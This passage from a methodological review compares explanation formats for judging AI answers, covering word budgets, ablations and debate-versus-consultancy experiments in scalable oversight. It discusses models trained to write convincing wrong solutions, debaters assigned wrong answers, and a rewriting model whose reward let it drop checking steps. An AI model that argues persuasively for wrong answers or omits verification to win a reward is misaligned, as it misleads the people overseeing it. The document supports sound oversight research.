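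The paper's statistics also contain a probable mistake. Zhou and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks for any difference among several groups, on accuracy, error location and time, and they report the same result for all three (a test statistic of 13.12, *p* = 0.004). Three different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is the most doubtful, because the average times differed by at most 7 seconds, with standard deviations of around 40. The comparisons between pairs of formats have separate figures without this problem.

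### How closely the formats matched

The tags gave every format the same solution and the same error, but the interactive versions had other advantages over plain text. They kept the problem and a short summary of its key values beside the solution. Each variable had its own colour throughout, and students could move through the steps with buttons. The pseudo-code version also had a panel that tracked the variables, and the graph had explanatory text beneath it.

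The summary repeated facts from the problem and added no new ones. It could still help, since a student could check each step against it without rereading the problem. Zhou and colleagues did not remove these features one at a time, so the comparison with plain text measures the features' combined effect. Students who used the interactive formats mostly rated the features neutrally or positively, but these ratings do not show that the features improved the students' verdicts.

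The three interactive versions shared most of these features, so comparing them is a better test of structure. Their accuracies ranged from 80.6% to 85.6%, with no significant differences. Accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with interactive text, which kept the solution as text, than with plain text, and 12 points higher with the graph. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the changes helped in combination, but weak evidence that a graph is easier to check than text.

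The groups also judged largely different problems. Each student saw one solution from each pool of 50, so with about 31 students per format, many of the solutions that one group judged were not shown to another group. Random selection balances difficulty on average, but it adds noise that the four-group design above would remove. The paper does not describe any check of the finished pages against the tags, which would be worthwhile because the language model that produced the pages could have corrected an error or reworded a step.

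### When a model does the rewriting

Kim and Lee's translator model shows how much can change in a rewrite that keeps the final answer. On 1,024 test problems, its answer matched the original solution's 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee also instructed it to use the "exact same reasoning". But the training rewarded it only for keeping the answer and for an AI judge's score of the result, so the reward didn't measure whether it kept the steps.

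In one published example, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. The original solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator's version gives 42 and 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

This is a serious loss for a judge. Kim and Lee also trained the model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Its wrong solution to the same problem also gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer as 126. The two solutions have essentially the same steps and differ in their last lines. Neither includes the step that would show which answer is right, so the judge has to work it out.

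The reward is another problem with using such a translator in a format experiment. It favoured more convincing versions of correct solutions but not of wrong ones, so a translator that can partly tell them apart might learn to present wrong solutions less clearly. This could be useful in practice, but in an experiment the rewritten version would then contain a clue to correctness that the original lacked. Kim and Lee did not test their translations on people, so it is unknown whether human judges would find the shorter versions easier to check.

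Templates and manual checks reduce these risks. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, gave 213 people advice on adjusting a simulated egg cooker. The advice came as a bar chart, a list of rules or ordinary sentences. GPT-4 wrote the sentences from a fixed template, and the researchers checked its output for factual errors. All three formats improved performance by similar amounts compared with no explanation. The participants were trying to cook an egg, not to decide whether the advice was correct, so the result is only indirect evidence about checkability, but it suggests that differences between formats can be small when the content is closely controlled.

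### Structured proofs

Education researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed. In 1983, Uri Leron proposed writing mathematical proofs in levels. The top level gives the plan, the next explains how to carry it out, and lower levels fill in the details. A passage between levels can explain why the proof takes its particular approach. Many educators recommended the format, although Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove its merits.

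*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested Leron's structured proof format on 300 mathematics students at leading American universities. Each student read one of two proofs, in either the usual linear format or Leron's, and then answered questions without looking back at it. One proof showed that an equation has no solution other than zero, and the other showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

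Readers of the structured version were better at choosing a good summary of the equation proof (76% compared with 63%) but worse at recognising how the proof about primes applied to an example (63% compared with 91%). The other seven questions showed no significant difference. With nine comparisons, the gain on the summary question (*p* = 0.043) could easily be due to chance.

Interviews with other students suggest a reason the format did not help more. Five of the six students in the main interviews, and nine of the twelve in a pilot, complained that the structured proofs jumped around. One drew arrows between the claims in the plan and the arguments for them further down. The levels made the plan easier to see but separated each claim from its support. A judge looking for an error needs to compare the two, so a structure that makes a proof easier to understand as a whole may also make its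 claims slower to check.

The two versions also differed in content. The structured version of the proof about primes has about 260 words and the linear version about 105, counting each formula as one word. The proof depends on constructing a special number, and the structured version describes two unsuccessful attempts to define it before giving one that works. The linear version gives only the successful definition, but it alone includes the small but necessary step of noting that the number is odd and therefore not divisible by 2. A content audit would have found both differences.

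The structured version also starts with its plan, which is similar to the summary that students later had to recognise. Adding a two-sentence plan to the linear proof might have produced the same gain. Neither proof contained an error, so the experiment measured comprehension rather than checkability.

### Structured abstracts

There has been a similar debate about the abstracts of scientific papers. A structured abstract divides the summary under headings such as "Aim", "Method" and "Results". For *Improving the Clarity of Journal Abstracts in Psychology* (2003), Hartley rewrote 24 ordinary abstracts in this form, adding information from the articles where a heading required it.

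| | Ordinary | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 133 words | 186 words |
| Information score (out of 14) | 5.5 | 9.7 |
| Clarity rating (out of 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The structured abstracts were 40% longer and scored 76% higher for information, so their higher clarity rating cannot be attributed to the headings alone. One of the 48 raters suggested that an ordinary abstract of equal length and detail might have been just as clear. The instructions also listed "informative" among the meanings of clarity, so an abstract could earn a higher clarity rating just for its extra content.

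Hartley's information score is a useful model for a content audit. It was based on 14 yes-or-no questions about details such as why the researchers did the study and where the participants came from. Two people scored the ordinary abstracts independently and then agreed on the results. But for the structured versions, they just added points for the information included in the rewriting. People reading those versions for the first time might have missed some of that information or noticed that something had been lost.

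Budgen, Kitchenham and colleagues (2008), in *Presenting software engineering results using structured abstracts*, estimated how much the headings contributed. Their 64 participants rated the clarity of abstracts of 25 papers on a ten-point scale and answered 18 questions about what each abstract contained. The structured versions again had more information. Across the 25 papers, clarity rose by about 0.4 points for each additional question that the structured version answered. Extending this trend to an abstract that gained headings but no information gives an improvement of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.8). The headings alone might therefore have had no effect, or an effect as large as the whole 1.2-point gain in Hartley's study.

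A direct test requires abstracts with the same content. Hartley and Betts (2007), in *The effects of spacing and titles on judgments of the effectiveness*, criticised earlier studies for changing the wording and content along with the layout, and wrote matched versions of four abstracts. Undergraduates and information scientists rated the structured versions significantly higher, but 225 academics and research workers did not. Headings and spacing can evidently improve ratings of the same content, but not reliably. The participants only rated the quality of the abstracts and did not have to find mistakes in them.

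In ordinary use, structured abstracts contain more than unstructured ones. *Structure formats of randomised controlled trial abstracts* examined 370 abstracts of medical trials from 2015. Those without headings averaged 269 words, and those with headings about 340. Descriptions of methods took up about 80 words in abstracts without headings and between 110 and 130 in those with them. Headings may prompt authors to supply details they would otherwise leave out, in which case the extra content mediates the format's effect.

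Counting words is a poor substitute for checking what a text contains. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a language model rewrote abstracts of surgical trials at two fixed lengths. Across the originals and the rewrites, the correlation between length and the number of required items reported was 0.29, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation in that number.

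Who writes the versions also matters. Hartley, in *Current findings from research on structured abstracts*, points out that researchers often wrote the structured abstracts themselves while campaigning for journals to adopt them. Someone who favours a format may write that version with more care, even when the facts are identical. Experimenters can guard against this by having people who don't know the hypothesis write all the versions, or by using the same strict template for every answer.

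### Whether a perfect match is possible

Arrangement can convey information, which suggests that no two structures have exactly the same content. Suppose that two quantities in a problem both equal 12. A line of prose that adds 12 and 30 does not show which 12 the solution used, but an arrow in a graph does, so the graph contains a checkable claim that the prose lacks. Prose can also express relations that a table usually leaves out, through words such as "because" and "although".

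Errors can be hard to match for the same reason. A missing step, one of the nine error types in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, may be easier to notice in a graph than in a paragraph. The graph may have a visible gap or a number with no line leading to it, while the paragraph can still read smoothly without the step. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single error type, but they had about 31 verdicts per type in each format, so they could have missed a large difference.

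A writer can put many of these relations into words, for example by specifying "the 12 pencils" or adding that a total comes from the first two steps. Others are harder to express. Chakraborty and colleagues intended all their formats to give the same advice, but they acknowledge that the length of a bar can show degrees of importance that are difficult to express in rules. Without the exact values, the rules give readers less precision than the chart, but adding those values would give them more.

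Researchers therefore have to decide whether a relation shown by position counts as content or structure, much as Larkin and Simon's geometry example requires a choice between counting only the displayed facts and counting everything a reader could infer. They could test both definitions by showing judges a solution as ordinary prose, as prose that states how each step depends on earlier ones, and as a graph. If the judges' accuracy were 70%, 79% and 80% respectively, most of the graph's advantage would come from making the dependencies explicit, and a developer could get nearly all of it by adding a few words to the prose. If accuracy were instead 70%, 71% and 80%, most of the advantage would come from the visual arrangement.

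## Giving every format the same word budget

A word budget gives every format the same limit, such as 200 words, and lets the writer choose the content, whereas a matched-content design fixes the content and lets the length vary. Without a common limit, formats can differ greatly in length. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares several kinds of explanation for AI answers, the shortest kind averaged 10 words and the longest about 46.

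### What a budget leaves open

As before, let L(*s*, *c*) be the number of words that structure *s* takes to display content *c*. Under a budget of *B* words, the writer can include only content for which L(*s*, *c*) is at most *B*. If *c*₁ is the content that ends up in the table and *c*₂ the content that ends up in the prose, the experiment measures

Y(table, *c*₁) − Y(prose, *c*₂).

Giving every format the same word budget measures the total effect of format, including any differences in content, rather than its effect when content is held fixed. This comparison suits a developer who wants judges to be as accurate as possible after reading 200 words.

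Formats with a lot of overhead do badly under a tight word limit. Suppose a table needs 20 words for its title and headings plus 8 words per content unit, while prose has no headings but needs 12 words per unit. A table of *B* words then holds (*B* − 20)/8 units, and a prose passage of the same length holds *B*/12.

| Budget | Units in the table | Units in the prose |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 4 |
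| 100 words | 10 | 8 |
| 200 words | 22 | 16 |
| 400 words | 47 | 33 |

The two formats hold the same amount of information at 60 words. Below that, the table holds less because its headings take up too much of the budget, and above it, the table holds more because its shorter entries save more words than the headings use.

Compressing the wording fits more content into a word budget, but the denser text may be harder to use, as González and colleagues' listeners seem to have found with the short summary. A budget can therefore put a format at a disadvantage both by removing content and by making the rest harder to follow.

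### Setting the limit

The researcher has to choose whether to measure length in words or tokens. Words are the natural unit for people, while tokens determine how much an AI judge has to process. The counts can differ because a long number is one word but may take several tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) converted *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, from words and characters to tokens, and warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

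A sensible rule is to count whatever reaches the judge, which means visible words for a person and every token, including tags, for an AI model. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) gave AI models tables in HTML, the language of web pages, and in Markdown, a lighter notation. Markdown took 8% to 17% fewer tokens, with similar accuracy, though a person would see much the same table either way. Headings and quotations should count for both kinds of judge. If quotations didn't count, a debater could paste in a whole page of the source.

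The limit can be a maximum or an exact target. A maximum lets a simple answer stay short. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) selected the words that best explained a model's predictions, up to a fixed maximum. In the two datasets with the longest texts, the vast majority of cases needed less than the maximum, so an exact target would have added unnecessary words. But under a maximum, one format may use all the words allowed and another only half, so researchers should also report actual lengths. A narrow range, such as 180 to 200 words, is a compromise.

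The simplest way to enforce a limit is to ask the model to keep to it, but language models have often been bad at counting their own words. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write a visible countdown as it goes. *LARFT* (2026) trains models to follow length instructions on 8,732 examples with limits from 10 to 4,000 words.

Truncation enforces the word limit but can remove the error the judge needs to find. If a wrong 300-word solution has one error, equally likely to be anywhere, cutting it to 200 words removes the error in a third of cases and leaves the judge with an unfinished solution that has nothing wrong in it.

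Rewriting keeps the answer complete, but it can drop steps, as Kim and Lee's translator did. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that rephrasing a model's justification to improve its style, without adding information, did not help AI judges tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that small wording changes may do little to distort a comparison, but the study did not test whether compression could hurt judges' accuracy.

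Sometimes a format cannot run at the common budget. *SLMJury* (2026) tested debates among small AI judges with a standard budget of 8,192 tokens. Three debates exceeded the models' input limit at that budget, so they ran with 4,096 tokens instead. The study reported them separately so that effects of the smaller budget would not be mistaken for effects of the debate design.

### Three ways to match a debate with a consultancy

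Suppose two debaters each give two 150-word speeches. The judge reads 2 × 2 × 150 = 600 words. A consultant who also gives two 150-word speeches produces only 300, so the debate is twice as long even though every speech has the same limit.

| What is equal | Debate | Consultancy | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per speech (150) | 4 speeches, 600 words | 2 speeches, 300 words | Total text |
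| Words per speaker (300) | 300 words each, 600 in all | 300 words, in any number of speeches | Total text, and perhaps speech length |
| Words per transcript (600) | 4 speeches of 150 words | 2 speeches of 300 words, or 4 of 150 | Words per speaker, and either the length or the number of each speaker's speeches |

Matching by speech is the same as matching by speaker if every speaker gives the same number of speeches. The two differ if, for example, the consultant speaks four times to match the total number of speeches in the debate. Each speech then has the same word budget, but the consultant has 600 words in total and each debater has 300.

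Matching by speaker measures the total effect of adding an opponent while the consultant's word limit stays the same. That effect combines the opponent's criticism with 300 extra words. Matching by transcript removes the extra words but gives the consultant twice as much room as a debater to build a case. Transcript matching is the better choice for testing whether debate helps only because judges read more.

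Even when a debate and a consultancy have the same word budget, the judge sees a different mix of arguments. In a 600-word debate, 300 words always support the correct answer. In a 600-word consultancy, either all 600 words support it or none do. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time, the average is 300 words in both formats, but only the debate guarantees that the judge hears the case for the correct answer.

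### Debates and consultancies with 900 words

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, matched the word budget by transcript in their main comparison. The task was like Michael and colleagues', but AI models replaced the human speakers. The models argued over two possible answers to a question about a story that the judge could not see. In the consultancies, the judge could ask the model questions.

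To limit length, the researchers asked debaters for 100 words per speech and consultants for 200. They generated extra candidate speeches and rejected those outside 70 to 150 words for debaters and 140 to 300 for consultants. If too few candidates passed, they filled the gap with rejected ones, cutting any that were too long. The limit applied to the argument the judge saw, including quotations, but not to the model's private notes.

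For both formats, a program checked each quotation against the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified only if it otherwise matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 3 |
| Speeches | 6 | 3 |
| Maximum words per speech | 150 | 300 |
| Maximum words per speaker | 450 | 900 |
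| Maximum words in all speeches | 900 | 900 |
| Accuracy of human judges | 88% | 78% |
| Accuracy of AI judges | 76% | 54% |

Without any transcript, people were right 60% of the time and the AI judge 48%. The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions.

The requested length was also equal, at 600 words per transcript, so debate's advantage probably did not come from having more text. The consultancies may even have been slightly longer, because the questions to the consultant did not count towards the 900 words. Debate did have another advantage in resources. The researchers used a model that rated persuasiveness to pick each speech from 16 candidates, so each debate drew on 96 candidates and each consultancy on 48.

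A word budget does not control what speakers choose to include, and the judges' mistakes suggest that this mattered a great deal. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

Khan and colleagues had tried other ways of matching length in smaller experiments with human judges. One, with 32 questions, compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. The next, with 16 questions, was the first to give consultants twice as many words as debaters, to test whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer. Debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that included both formats, and accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed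 between 86% and 92% across the series. But the researchers changed the questions, models and prompts between experiments, so the results cannot show how much of debate's advantage disappeared when the lengths became equal.

The AI judge clearly responded to length, because in a tournament between debaters with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words, those who wrote more won more often. But win rates measure how persuasive the debaters were, not how often the judge was right. Accuracy need not change if both debaters gain equally from longer speeches.

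The models were from 2023, and the judges' main handicap was that they could not see the story. The experiment is still one of the clearest debate comparisons at equal length, but the 10-point and 22-point gaps apply to one word budget and one kind of task.

### Several budgets instead of one

A single word budget shows how the formats compare at only one length. To see whether the comparison changes with length, the researcher has to repeat it at several budgets, as in this invented example.

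| Budget | Accuracy with prose | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 62% | 54% |
| 100 words | 68% | 64% |
| 200 words | 71% | 74% |
| 400 words | 72% | 79% |

Prose is 4 points better than debate at 100 words, but debate is 7 points better at 400, so a researcher who tested only one of these budgets would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold at the other. Debaters can barely state their positions in 100 words, whereas prose has little left to add after 200.

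The curves also show how many words each format needs to reach a given accuracy. Prose reaches 68% at 100 words. Debate would need about 140 words, if its accuracy rises steadily between 100 and 200. Debate needs 200 words to reach 74%, an accuracy that prose never reaches.

Sweeps need many verdicts. With accuracy around 70% and 200 verdicts per cell, the difference between two formats has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is too large to detect most of the gaps in the table. Reducing it to 1.5 points takes nearly 1,900 verdicts per cell, or about 15,000 for all eight cells, which is feasible with AI judges but rarely with human ones.

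In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied how much of a text human judges saw. They trained a model to pick out the words of a film review that best showed whether it was positive or negative. Participants saw only those words, which made up between 10% and 50% of the review, and guessed the reviewer's opinion. Others saw the same number of words picked at random. This control is valuable because people would probably do better with more words of any kind.

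The table gives participants' F1 scores on the negative reviews. F1 combines the share of those reviews they recognised with how often they were right when they called a review negative.

| Share of the review shown | Words picked by the model | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The model's choice of words made no difference at 10% but a clear one at 40%. An experiment that tested only the shortest length would have made the selection look useless.

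Shen and colleagues also conclude that the shortest selections were worse than random text, because overall accuracy was 0.61 with the selections and 0.63 with random text. That gap is small, and the significance test they report compares how often participants answered "positive" or "negative" rather than how often they were right. The two accuracy curves may therefore start at about the same point instead of crossing. The participants also had no AI answer to check, so the study is more useful as an example of the design than as a measure of checkability.

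Khan and colleagues varied length indirectly by running one to six rounds with AI judges, which raised the maximum from 300 to 1,800 words. Accuracy in consultancies improved with more rounds. In debates, accuracy stayed high for the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, but fell after two rounds for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The advantage of debate depended on the number of rounds as well as the judge. Extra rounds add replies and questions as well as words, so this is not a pure test of length.

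Recent studies of AI judges also found little benefit from longer debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic assessed another model's solution to a coding or logic problem. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, seeing the later speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged at least 94% of the time. *MADRAG* (2026) used a debate to help an AI judge score student essays, and a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Each study compares only two lengths, too few to show where accuracy peaks.

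### Budgets of questions

Setting a word budget assumes that the judge reads everything. If the judge can check selected points, the number of checks may be a better measure of the judge's effort. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, treats human judgement as a resource to be used as few times as possible in a debate.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the "debate query complexity" of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate about it correctly. One of its proofs uses a computation made of logic gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second either accepts the whole computation or points to one gate whose output is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

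With *m* gates, the judge needs log₂ *m* bits to read which gate the second debater has chosen, one bit for its claimed output and two for its inputs:

log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), the first debater writes about a million bits and the judge reads 23 bits. A word limit on the transcript would rule out this debate, even though the judge has almost nothing to do. The proof assumes that the honest debater never misses an error and that the judge never misreads a gate, neither of which is guaranteed in a real debate.

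A small experiment in 2026 tested question budgets with AI judges. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a plausible wrong one. The debaters had a page-long description of each continent. The judge did not, but could ask another model, the oracle, whether the description supported a claim. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

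Each question had three debates, for a total of 318. The judges saw the same transcripts at every budget from 0 to 5 questions, so the length and content of the debates stayed constant and only the number of checks varied.

| Questions allowed | Wrong side won, 70B judge | Wrong side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | – |

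A few checks made both judges worse. The larger judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to 28 with a single question, too large a change to be chance. The smaller judge's increase with one question could easily be noise, although its increase with two is harder to dismiss. Zero errors in 39 debates with 20 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%, so this perfect score does not show that 20 questions are better than none, or even better than five.

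The experimenter read the debates that a judge decided correctly without questions but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, and the oracle indicated that it was false. For example, one question was whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no".

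The smaller judge more often asked the oracle about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle correctly confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as support for the wrong answer. This happened in about 80% of the smaller judge's cases.

Separate experiments could measure the harm from each of these two failures. Replacing the oracle's mistaken replies with correct ones, while keeping the judge's questions, would show how much of the harm came from the oracle. Giving judges questions that a person chose for relevance would show how much came from poorly chosen questions. Both experiments should cover the full range of question budgets, because comparing 0 with 2 questions would make checking look harmful, while comparing 0 with 20 would show no harm.

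## Removing parts of a format: evidence from debate experiments

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy when both had the same word budget, but this result does not show which part of a debate helps the judge. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove one component of a format and measure how judges' performance changes.

Removing a component usually changes something else too. For instance, a debate without rebuttals is also shorter. A researcher can control for length by replacing the component with other text of the same length. Suppose judges are 80% accurate with a full debate, 74% accurate without the rebuttals, and 76% accurate when each debater repeats their opening speech instead of rebutting. Removing the rebuttals lowers accuracy by 6 points, of which 2 come from the shorter length and 4 from losing what the rebuttals contain.

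### Control texts

| Control text | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant padding | Length | Everything that bears on the answer |
| Repetition | Length and subject | New content units |
| Shuffled order | Length and content units | Arrangement |
| Explanation without reasons | The look of an explanation | Reasons |

A study needs three versions (the real text, the control and no text) to separate the effect of what the control leaves out from the effect of what it keeps. The first effect is the difference in results between the real text and the control, and the second is the difference between the control and no text.

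Shuffling works well for a list of independent facts but less well for a calculation. A sentence such as "subtract this from the total" loses its meaning when it comes before the total, so shuffling removes content as well as arrangement.

The explanation without reasons comes from an experiment in Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Two experimenters asked 120 people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

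| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request without thinking until granting it would inconvenience them. If so, an empty explanation might sway a judge who has little at stake but not one who loses money by accepting a wrong answer.

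The copying-machine study is more useful for its design than for its findings, which are weak evidence because each group had only 15 to 25 people. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points across both sizes of favour, with a standard error of about 11. For small favours alone, the effect was 33 points, with a standard error of 14. The post also describes two experiments from 1985 that failed to reproduce the result, although they used somewhat different requests.

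*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the design to a mock-up of a meal recommendation app. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw placebic (empty) ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

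| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad, which the mother disliked | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues suggest that studies of explanations should use a placebic explanation as a baseline, because comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of being given a reason.

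However, their own placebo was not quite empty. Users were told that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason adds no information, but the promise of the best result is a new claim, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The groups were also tiny. If explanations did not affect the choice of meal, a split at least as uneven as 0 and 4 would still occur about 9% of the time.

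Empty explanations can also reduce trust. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with help from an AI system, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest (*My, my, how can I resist you?*). Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the system works. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in an image classification experiment that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*). An empty explanation is therefore not a neutral baseline, which is another reason to include a group with no explanation.

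These studies measured trust or compliance, not whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The parts of a debate

Debate has the most developed set of ablations. A debate can give the judge a stronger model's answer, arguments for it, evidence for both sides, and rebuttals, and researchers have built baselines that leave out one or more of these.

| Format | What the judge receives | What the next format adds |
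|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | A stronger model's answer |
| Answers without transcripts | The question and one or more proposed answers | An argument for one answer |
| Single consultancy | One speaker's case | The case for the other answer |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | Both cases side by side |
| Double consultancy | Both cases in one transcript, by speakers who never see each other's arguments | Rebuttals |
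| Debate | Both cases and the rebuttals | – |

The first two formats are the same for a two-option multiple-choice question, because the judge already sees both answers. They are very different for a programming problem, where a stronger model's program may be the most useful thing the judge receives.

Ensembled consultancy can raise accuracy even if the judge doesn't check anything more carefully. Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer an 80% chance of being right when the consultant defends the correct answer, and 70% when the consultant defends the wrong one. In single consultancy, the judge always sides with the consultant and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the correct answer gets 80% from the first transcript and 30% from the second, which average to 55%, so the judge's verdict is correct. Averaging cancels the judge's general tendency to agree with the consultant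 and leaves the small difference between the two cases.

### Debate as a source of missing information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side, and four models served as judges on the text tasks.

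The table shows how debate compared with direct answering on the text tasks.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most consistently when it gave the judge information the judge lacked. In those cases, the debates passed on some of the article's content, but every judge still did better with the article itself than with a debate about it.

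Debate also beat consultancy on both kinds of text task. Each speaker had about 150 words per turn, so three rounds came to about 900 words in a debate and 450 in a consultancy, not counting the judge's questions. The extra words probably don't explain the result, because cutting both formats from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

However, single consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. On the tasks with a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so the same judge would score 88%.

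They reused existing transcripts for this comparison. They selected the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice and compared them with open debates, in which one debater defends that choice and the other opposes it. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were now more accurate with consultancy than with debate. But when the model's choice was wrong, judges caught the error much more often with debate. Which format looks better therefore depends on how often the consultant is right.

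### What remains when the rebuttals go

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) introduced ensembled and double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B to argue about short stories and tested them on 433 questions. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of each story that the speakers quoted. Before being trained to win debates, the debate model chose which answer to defend on each question. They called a question easier if it chose the correct answer and harder if it chose the wrong one.

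| Judge accuracy | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Double consultancy closed 7 of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate. On the easier questions it closed nearly the whole gap.

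The 3-point step from ensembled to double consultancy is the easiest to interpret. The judge receives the same kind of speeches from the same model in both, so the gain probably comes from seeing the two cases together. The 4-point step from single to ensembled consultancy reflects both the other side's evidence and the averaging effect described above. Arnesen and colleagues limited that effect by training the judge on human verdicts. Before that training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time.

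The last 2 points combine the effect of rebuttal with any effect of the speakers' training, because Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to win single consultancies. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since verdicts were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side can answer the other, as after two-round debates.

This could mean that the debaters rebutted each other badly or that the judge ignored good rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence of the second when they read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had misjudged. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the mistakes, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. A better judge might therefore have benefited from the rebuttals.

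Training to win debates raised judge accuracy by 4 points, while training to win consultancies had no clear effect. But the trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Judges therefore saw more evidence, and the gain could come from the extra quotations, better arguments or both. Limiting the debaters to the same number of quoted words before and after training would help separate these explanations.

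The consultants changed in the opposite direction. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated material from the first. This made the second speech close to a repetition control, at least for evidence. Judges were about as accurate with two rounds of consultancy as with one.

### When arguments make judges worse

Two 2026 studies that share two authors reached opposite conclusions about debate. Elasky and Nakasako published the first, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, in February. Its speakers wrote their own solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles and could agree with each other. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5 nano judged GPT-5 mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

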